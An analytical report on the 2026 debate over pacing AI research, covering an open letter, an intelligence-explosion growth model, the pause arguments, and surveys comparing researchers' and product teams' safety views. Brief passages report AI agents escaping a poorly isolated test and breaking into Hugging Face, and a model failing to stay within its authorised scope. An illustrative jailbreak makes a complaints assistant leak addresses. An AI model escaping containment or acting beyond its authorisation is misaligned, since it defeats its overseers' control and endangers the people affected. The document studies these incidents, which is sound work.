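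Senior managers also signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Gold, Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the letter's wording. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

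This support makes the signatures harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with their boss, which is weaker evidence of conviction than defying an employer would be. But nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, which suggests that some of them still saw a risk in signing. At least one named signer, Swante Scholz of Google, criticized his own company, writing that he worried it was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

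The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the signers also disagreed about what should happen next. In the published comments, David Clyde of OpenAI said he was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Song called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and hoped it might never be necessary, but thought nobody could safely invent the tools for it in the middle of a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted more of the research directed towards safety, without reducing the total.

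Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded because its organisers avoided words such as "pause", did not spell out the risks, and separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one. He is probably right, but this also means that the number of signatures doesn't measure support for an immediate slowdown. Hadfield, and perhaps Song, would not have signed a call for one.

### What a signature can show

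A public signature can help people coordinate, because a researcher who would accept a slowdown may keep quiet until they know that people at rival companies agree. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave this as his reason for signing in July.

Signatures can't show what share of the field agrees, because there is no record of how many people saw the letter or how many read it and rejected it. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so its 191 signers are a tiny fraction of the company, but they could be a much larger fraction of the people there who build advanced models. The AI Impacts surveys are a better source for the opinions of researchers in general, despite their low response rates. Only about a third of respondents in 2024 wanted AI to progress more slowly.

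Following individual researchers shows more about how far views have moved than counting signatures does. Bengio supported more research in 2015, a pause in 2023 and a conditional ban in 2025. LeCun signed the 2015 letter but later opposed the pause. Krakovna signed the 2015 letter as a doctoral student at Harvard and signed again as a Google researcher in 2026. These records are limited by which statements each person was asked to sign.

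### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

The July signers did not explain how automating AI research could make progress run out of control. Two months later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) set out the reasoning. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Song, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A later paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), lists the Chan and Winter paper as a working paper from two policy research groups, so it had not been through conference review.

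Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. They focus on software because a better AI system can start work on its successor almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. As AI systems do more of the research, they produce better ones, which can do still more of it.

New ideas also get harder to find, so this loop could speed up or die away. Chan and colleagues write the rate of improvement as

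dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

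Earlier work by Ho and Whitfill gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

These estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The data also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power, which probably makes software research look more productive than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. Some omissions, such as improvements developers make after a model's main training, would push r the other way. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people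 who had published papers, so their result also depends on which papers are counted as part of the field.

Computing power may be the most serious obstacle. According to the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. Training runs that last three months or more would also slow progress, as would any research task that AI can't do. The 17-month calculation leaves out all of these, and the 17 months start only once AI does all the research.

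Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They base this partly on the companies' own figures and partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take a person several months. They call this extrapolation tentative. Their central claim, that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, does not depend on the date.

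They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and to prepare ways to slow the expansion of automated research, but they do not call for an immediate pause. Options include limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period and overseeing data centres more closely, with procedures for stopping particular work. These proposals make the "tools" in the July letter, which Pachocki, Clark and Song had also signed, somewhat more specific.

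### The arguments over slowing down

Supporters of a slowdown mainly argue that safety work needs time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in July that safety staff have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and that they will eventually meet a problem that takes longer. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

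Opponents of a slowdown often reply that it would let someone else take the lead. Several people who signed the July letter take this concern seriously. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its advantage and not slow down while competitors advance. According to Willison, Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper at NeurIPS in 2020, has warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

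Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains by breaking it, but an agreement that each side can check might. In a February 2026 interview in Transformer, Yoshua Bengio said that countries have a rational interest in such an agreement, since each wants the others to follow rules, and he gave nuclear weapons as a precedent.

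The risk of losing the lead is a convincing argument against one company or country stopping alone. It is a much weaker argument against developing ways to verify an agreement, since without them each side must either race or trust its rival. Nuclear agreements are only a partly useful precedent. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether one is training a new model or answering customers' questions. And once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, no later agreement can recall the copies.

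Other opponents think the dangerous systems are too remote to justify slowing down. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun remains unconvinced and did not sign an October 2026 statement by 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked developers to keep AI systems capable of cyber attacks off outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They also wanted an international body to set standards and record failures. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, quotes LeCun as calling this year's break-ins engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat.

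LeCun has a point, because the agents at Hugging Face escaped from a badly isolated test and did nothing that required superhuman intelligence. But isolating a test properly is an engineering measure, so someone could agree with him about the incidents and still support most of what the October signers wanted. The disagreement matters more in deciding whether to slow AI development in general. If dangerous systems are decades away, slowing down now would delay useful medicines for little benefit, but if Chan and colleagues are even roughly right about the speed of automation, waiting for clearer evidence could leave too little time to act on it.

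Researchers in AI ethics object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, as support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, publicly rejected the letter. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing rather than imagined future minds, and their examples included exploiting workers and deploying biased systems. Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument to thousands of people at NeurIPS in 2025.

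The pause letter's signers mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as future AI minds, and they wanted companies to be liable for harm. Independent audits could catch both biased systems and dangerous ones. The objection that such letters distract from present harms fits the July 2026 letter better, because its signers wrote almost entirely about the speed of AI research. A small government office might well have to choose between preparing for rapid AI research and investigating biased hiring software.

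Another worry is that the wrong people would gain the power to slow AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who signed in the hope of finding a better design, wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules limited to public models would push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders couldn't examine. Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could also hold back every company except one it favoured. A badly designed system could therefore be worse than none, which is a good reason to design the rules before anyone needs them.

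### The weeks before NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS in December is the first of the three big machine learning conferences since the July letter, which appeared after ICLR and ICML had met. Much of the discussion in between took place elsewhere. At The Curve in Berkeley, the main policy question was how to pace AI if people decided to, according to Mowshowitz, who was there. Most of the attendees who answered a question on a poster, many of them not researchers, expected AI to train a better successor by itself within two years.

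In *AI #195* in mid-November, Mowshowitz urged people to decide whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to achieve one. Many arguments about pace mix these two questions, such as the argument that a pause is a bad idea because China would not agree to it.

Later that month, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed using such figures to measure the pace of progress, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. It would give companies a common number to report, but it mostly reflects initial training and could miss progress from later training or better tools.

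## How researchers' views compare with those of product teams

The main surveys of AI researchers did not ask a separate sample of people who build and release AI products about safety. AI Impacts, AAAI and University College London found their respondents through papers or a professional society, which leaves out most product staff. Any comparison between the two groups therefore has to rely on indirect evidence: differences between university and company experts in the same survey, interviews with people who work on products, and what companies did when safety work and product work needed the same staff or time.

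### University and company experts

The Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States online between August and October 2024. It found them by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including NeurIPS and AAAI.

University and company experts differed most over trust in companies. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of company experts.

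| View | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 55% | 63% |

Only the gap in the top row is clearly too large to be due to chance. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the whole sample, and the margin for each group of employees is wider. If 700 of the experts worked at universities and 200 at companies, for example, a gap would have to be about eight points to be statistically significant. The other two gaps are about that size, and Pew describes the two groups' views of the government as similar.

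Pew also asked the American public, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies, almost the same share as among university experts, so the company experts were the unusual group. Only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. University experts were about three times as likely to expect this, but they trusted the companies no more than the public did.

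More than half of them also doubted that the government could regulate AI well. Even so, 56 per cent of all the experts worried more that the government would do too little than too much. Pew asked these questions before the 2024 presidential election, and opinions of the government may have changed since.

Several things could explain the gap in trust, and one survey can't separate them. Company experts may have seen safeguards that outsiders don't know about. People who distrust companies are less likely to take a job at one, and those who do may be reluctant to call their colleagues irresponsible. Pew asked about American companies in general, so a company expert could also have been thinking of a rival.

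Nearly two in five company experts lacked confidence in companies, and the rest included people who had only "some" confidence or were not sure. In a follow-up interview, one expert at a private company said that companies had "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that it had much influence on what they chose to build and how quickly they released it.

General optimism about AI also differed less by employer than by gender. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. The gap between company and university experts was eight points, and some of that could be due to gender if the company group contained more men.

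The 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues found hardly any difference between university and company researchers on the chance of a catastrophe. Both groups gave a median of 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the same median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, with a median of 12.75 per cent against 10 per cent for university researchers.

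Equal medians can hide a modest difference because so many people answer in round numbers. But the median answer on extinction did vary with other characteristics. It was 9 per cent among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. It was 10 per cent among researchers who had graduated in Asia, compared with 5 per cent among those who had graduated in Europe or North America.

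University and company researchers therefore seem to agree more about how dangerous AI could become than about whether companies will handle it responsibly. This conclusion is tentative because the two surveys sampled different people a year apart. Gates's 2022 interviews support the point about danger, since academics and industry researchers accepted the arguments about alignment at similar rates.

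Company researchers were also less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. If 30 per cent of the non-respondents worked in industry, for example, about 18 per cent of the respondents would have too, and roughly one in ten company researchers would have replied, compared with one in six of the others.

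Giving the company researchers' answers more weight would barely change the medians, because the two groups' medians were nearly the same. The more serious problem is that the company researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. Some employers discourage staff from answering questions about the dangers of their products, and a promise of anonymity won't reassure everyone.

### Why company researchers are a poor substitute for product teams

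Pew's company group probably includes some people who work on products. About half of the 21 events Pew drew from were trade or practitioner conferences, such as The AI Summit New York and World Summit AI, which attract speakers who sell or manage AI systems. But the proceedings of a conference like NeurIPS list far more people than a trade show's speaker list does. Pew also divides its results only by type of employer, so a product manager at a bank and a research scientist at Google would both count as company experts.

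AI Impacts invited only people who had published at research venues, so its company group is even further from a product team.

Researchers and product managers have jobs different enough to produce different opinions. A company researcher runs experiments to answer a question, and "we don't know whether this is safe" can be a respectable result. A product manager given that result still has to decide whether to release the product. The manager is also responsible for sales, complaints and breakdowns, often in a system built around a model that somebody else trained.

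It is hard to guess whether researchers or product teams would worry more. A product manager who spends the day watching an AI assistant misread invoices may struggle to imagine the same technology escaping human control. But product managers also see what thousands of customers do with the system, including things no researcher would have thought to test. Some were worried enough to sign "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026.

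### What product teams mean by safety

Product teams tend to use the word "safety" for faults in their own software. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), interviewers asked practitioners an open question about how they saw AI safety. Downstream developers are people who build software on top of existing AI models. They consistently took the question to be about concrete engineering failures:

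- hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact;
- leaks of private information;
- bias;
- unreliable behaviour.

In the survey that followed the interviews, participants judged specific failures instead of AI safety in general. Otherwise, a product manager and an alignment researcher could both have called AI safety "very important" while thinking of almost entirely different things, which would have made the two groups' answers hard to compare. Most of the failures on the survey's list would count as ethics or reliability rather than safety under the narrow definition that Silva and Oduro used to count conference papers.

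The interviews are weak evidence about what practitioners think of existential risk, because the interviewers wanted to know about risks in software that uses AI and had invited people to discuss their work.

The practitioners' concerns are similar to those of ordinary conference researchers. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) that 70 per cent of Pew's experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 60 per cent about misuse of data and 55 per cent about bias. The average conference researcher may therefore have more in common with product teams than with alignment specialists on present harms.

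Earlier work on fairness shows that researchers and product teams can agree on a problem but favour different solutions. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 industry practitioners and surveyed another 267. Academic researchers had mostly designed algorithms to make a model's decisions fairer, while practitioners more often wanted to collect better data and to find unfair behaviour before their customers did. Many academic tests also required data on each user's race or gender, which product teams often didn't have.

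### One jailbreak, described twice

An example shows how researchers and product teams could describe the same fault. Suppose a telephone company's AI complaints assistant has been trained never to give out customers' addresses, but a customer finds a wording that makes it do so.

A university researcher who hears about this would want to know how general the fault is. She tries the wording on several models, finds that it works on most, and looks for the reason. In her paper, she argues that safety training has taught the models to refuse familiar requests without teaching them what to protect. She thinks the leaked addresses matter less than what a more capable system with the same weakness might do. The paper appears at a conference more than six months later.

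The product team opens an incident report the same afternoon and finds that 40 of the month's two million conversations revealed an address. The company's lawyers want to know whom they have to tell. An engineer suggests a filter that blocks any reply containing an address, but a quick test shows that it would also block 0.5 per cent of ordinary replies, such as confirmations of where a repair engineer will visit, affecting 10,000 conversations a month. The manager decides to switch off the assistant's access to addresses until the engineers write a more precise filter.

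Both descriptions are accurate, and in this case the product team acts much faster. The researcher and the manager disagree later, once the new filter works and the manager closes the report. The researcher would say the model still has the fault and somebody will eventually find a wording the filter misses. The manager could reply that every product has faults behind its safeguards and the team has 30 other reports to deal with.

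In a survey, a researcher and a member of a product team might both rate the seriousness of the same jailbreak as 4 out of 5. A more informative question would be what has to happen before they consider the problem solved.

### Who can delay a launch

Product managers often have less power to stop a release than their title suggests. For *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in related jobs. They found widespread uncertainty about what responsible use of AI required. Product managers often assumed another team was handling ethics, and their employers gave them few incentives or clear instructions to handle it themselves.

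Some acted anyway, choosing steps small enough not to need a senior manager's approval, such as adding checks within their own team or setting stricter standards for handling data. These steps can catch a leak like the one at the telephone company, but they can't do much about a problem that requires the company to miss its launch date, because that decision does need a senior manager's approval.

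Ali and colleagues studied the people whose job is to raise these problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development, who described three obstacles:

- Their companies organised work around product launches, so ethics struggled to get priority.
- Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethical improvements are hard to measure.
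- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on.

The telephone company illustrates the difficulty with targets. A manager can show that the assistant closed 8 per cent more complaints after an update, but nobody can show how many addresses it would have leaked without an extra month of testing. The company's figures therefore record that month only as a delay.

Ali and colleagues found that workers who raised ethical concerns took a considerable personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups. Silence on a product team is therefore hard to interpret, because an engineer who says nothing in a launch meeting may see no problem or may be afraid of the consequences of objecting.

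The study covers only one side of these disputes, because the interviewees were the people trying to change how the products were made. A product manager might remember the same dispute as a meeting where somebody raised a vague worry two days before launch and couldn't say what would resolve it. Interviewing people on both sides about the same launch would be useful.

Conference researchers also work to deadlines and targets. An author who misses the NeurIPS deadline has to wait for another conference, and a student's career can depend on the number of accepted papers. Researchers wrote the 2020 impact statements last, much as a product team might leave its safety review until the week of the launch. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the fact that a flawed product can affect a million people within a day, while a flawed paper seldom harms anyone directly.

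At the companies with the most advanced models, people well above the product team hold the formal power to delay a release. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee major model launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. As the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who publishes at the main machine learning conferences, had more formal authority over OpenAI's launches than most of the people who worked on its products.

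### What company decisions reveal

The best-known complaint that products had taken priority over safety came from Jan Leike, a researcher who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever until May 2024. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When he left, Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed publicly that the company had a lot more to do.

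Leike knew firsthand how OpenAI had treated his team, and he gave up a senior job before making the criticism. He had also been competing with the product teams for computing power, and almost any research lead would want more of it. His complaint was about the priorities of OpenAI's leaders, so it is little evidence of what the engineers who worked on ChatGPT thought. They may have agreed with him and had no say in how the company divided its computing power.

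In August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Those engineers could no longer add features that customers would pay for, so the move is better evidence of management's priorities than a public statement would be.

It is much weaker evidence of what the 150 engineers thought. Some may have asked for the change, and others may have resented leaving a product half-finished. The work is also closer to what practitioners tend to mean by AI safety, such as preventing privacy leaks and unreliable behaviour, than to alignment research. A manager could order all of it without any view on existential risk, because customers don't want an insecure product.

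A month later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Alignment researchers and product managers both had good reason to want a delay, because a model that does things its users never intended is also one that customers can't trust with their files. We therefore can't tell from the decision whose argument persuaded the company's leaders, or whether they needed persuading.

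Outside pressure may also have mattered. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another accident would have been damaging for OpenAI even if nobody there had changed their mind about the risks. Managers have to consider lawsuits, regulators and reputation as well as what their staff believe.

Public decisions are also a biased sample. A cancelled launch makes the news, particularly when the company has already announced a date. If a product team asks for another month of testing and its managers refuse, the product comes out on time and outsiders rarely hear about the request. An anonymous survey inside the companies could ask research and product staff whether they had ever wanted to delay a release, and what happened if they said so.
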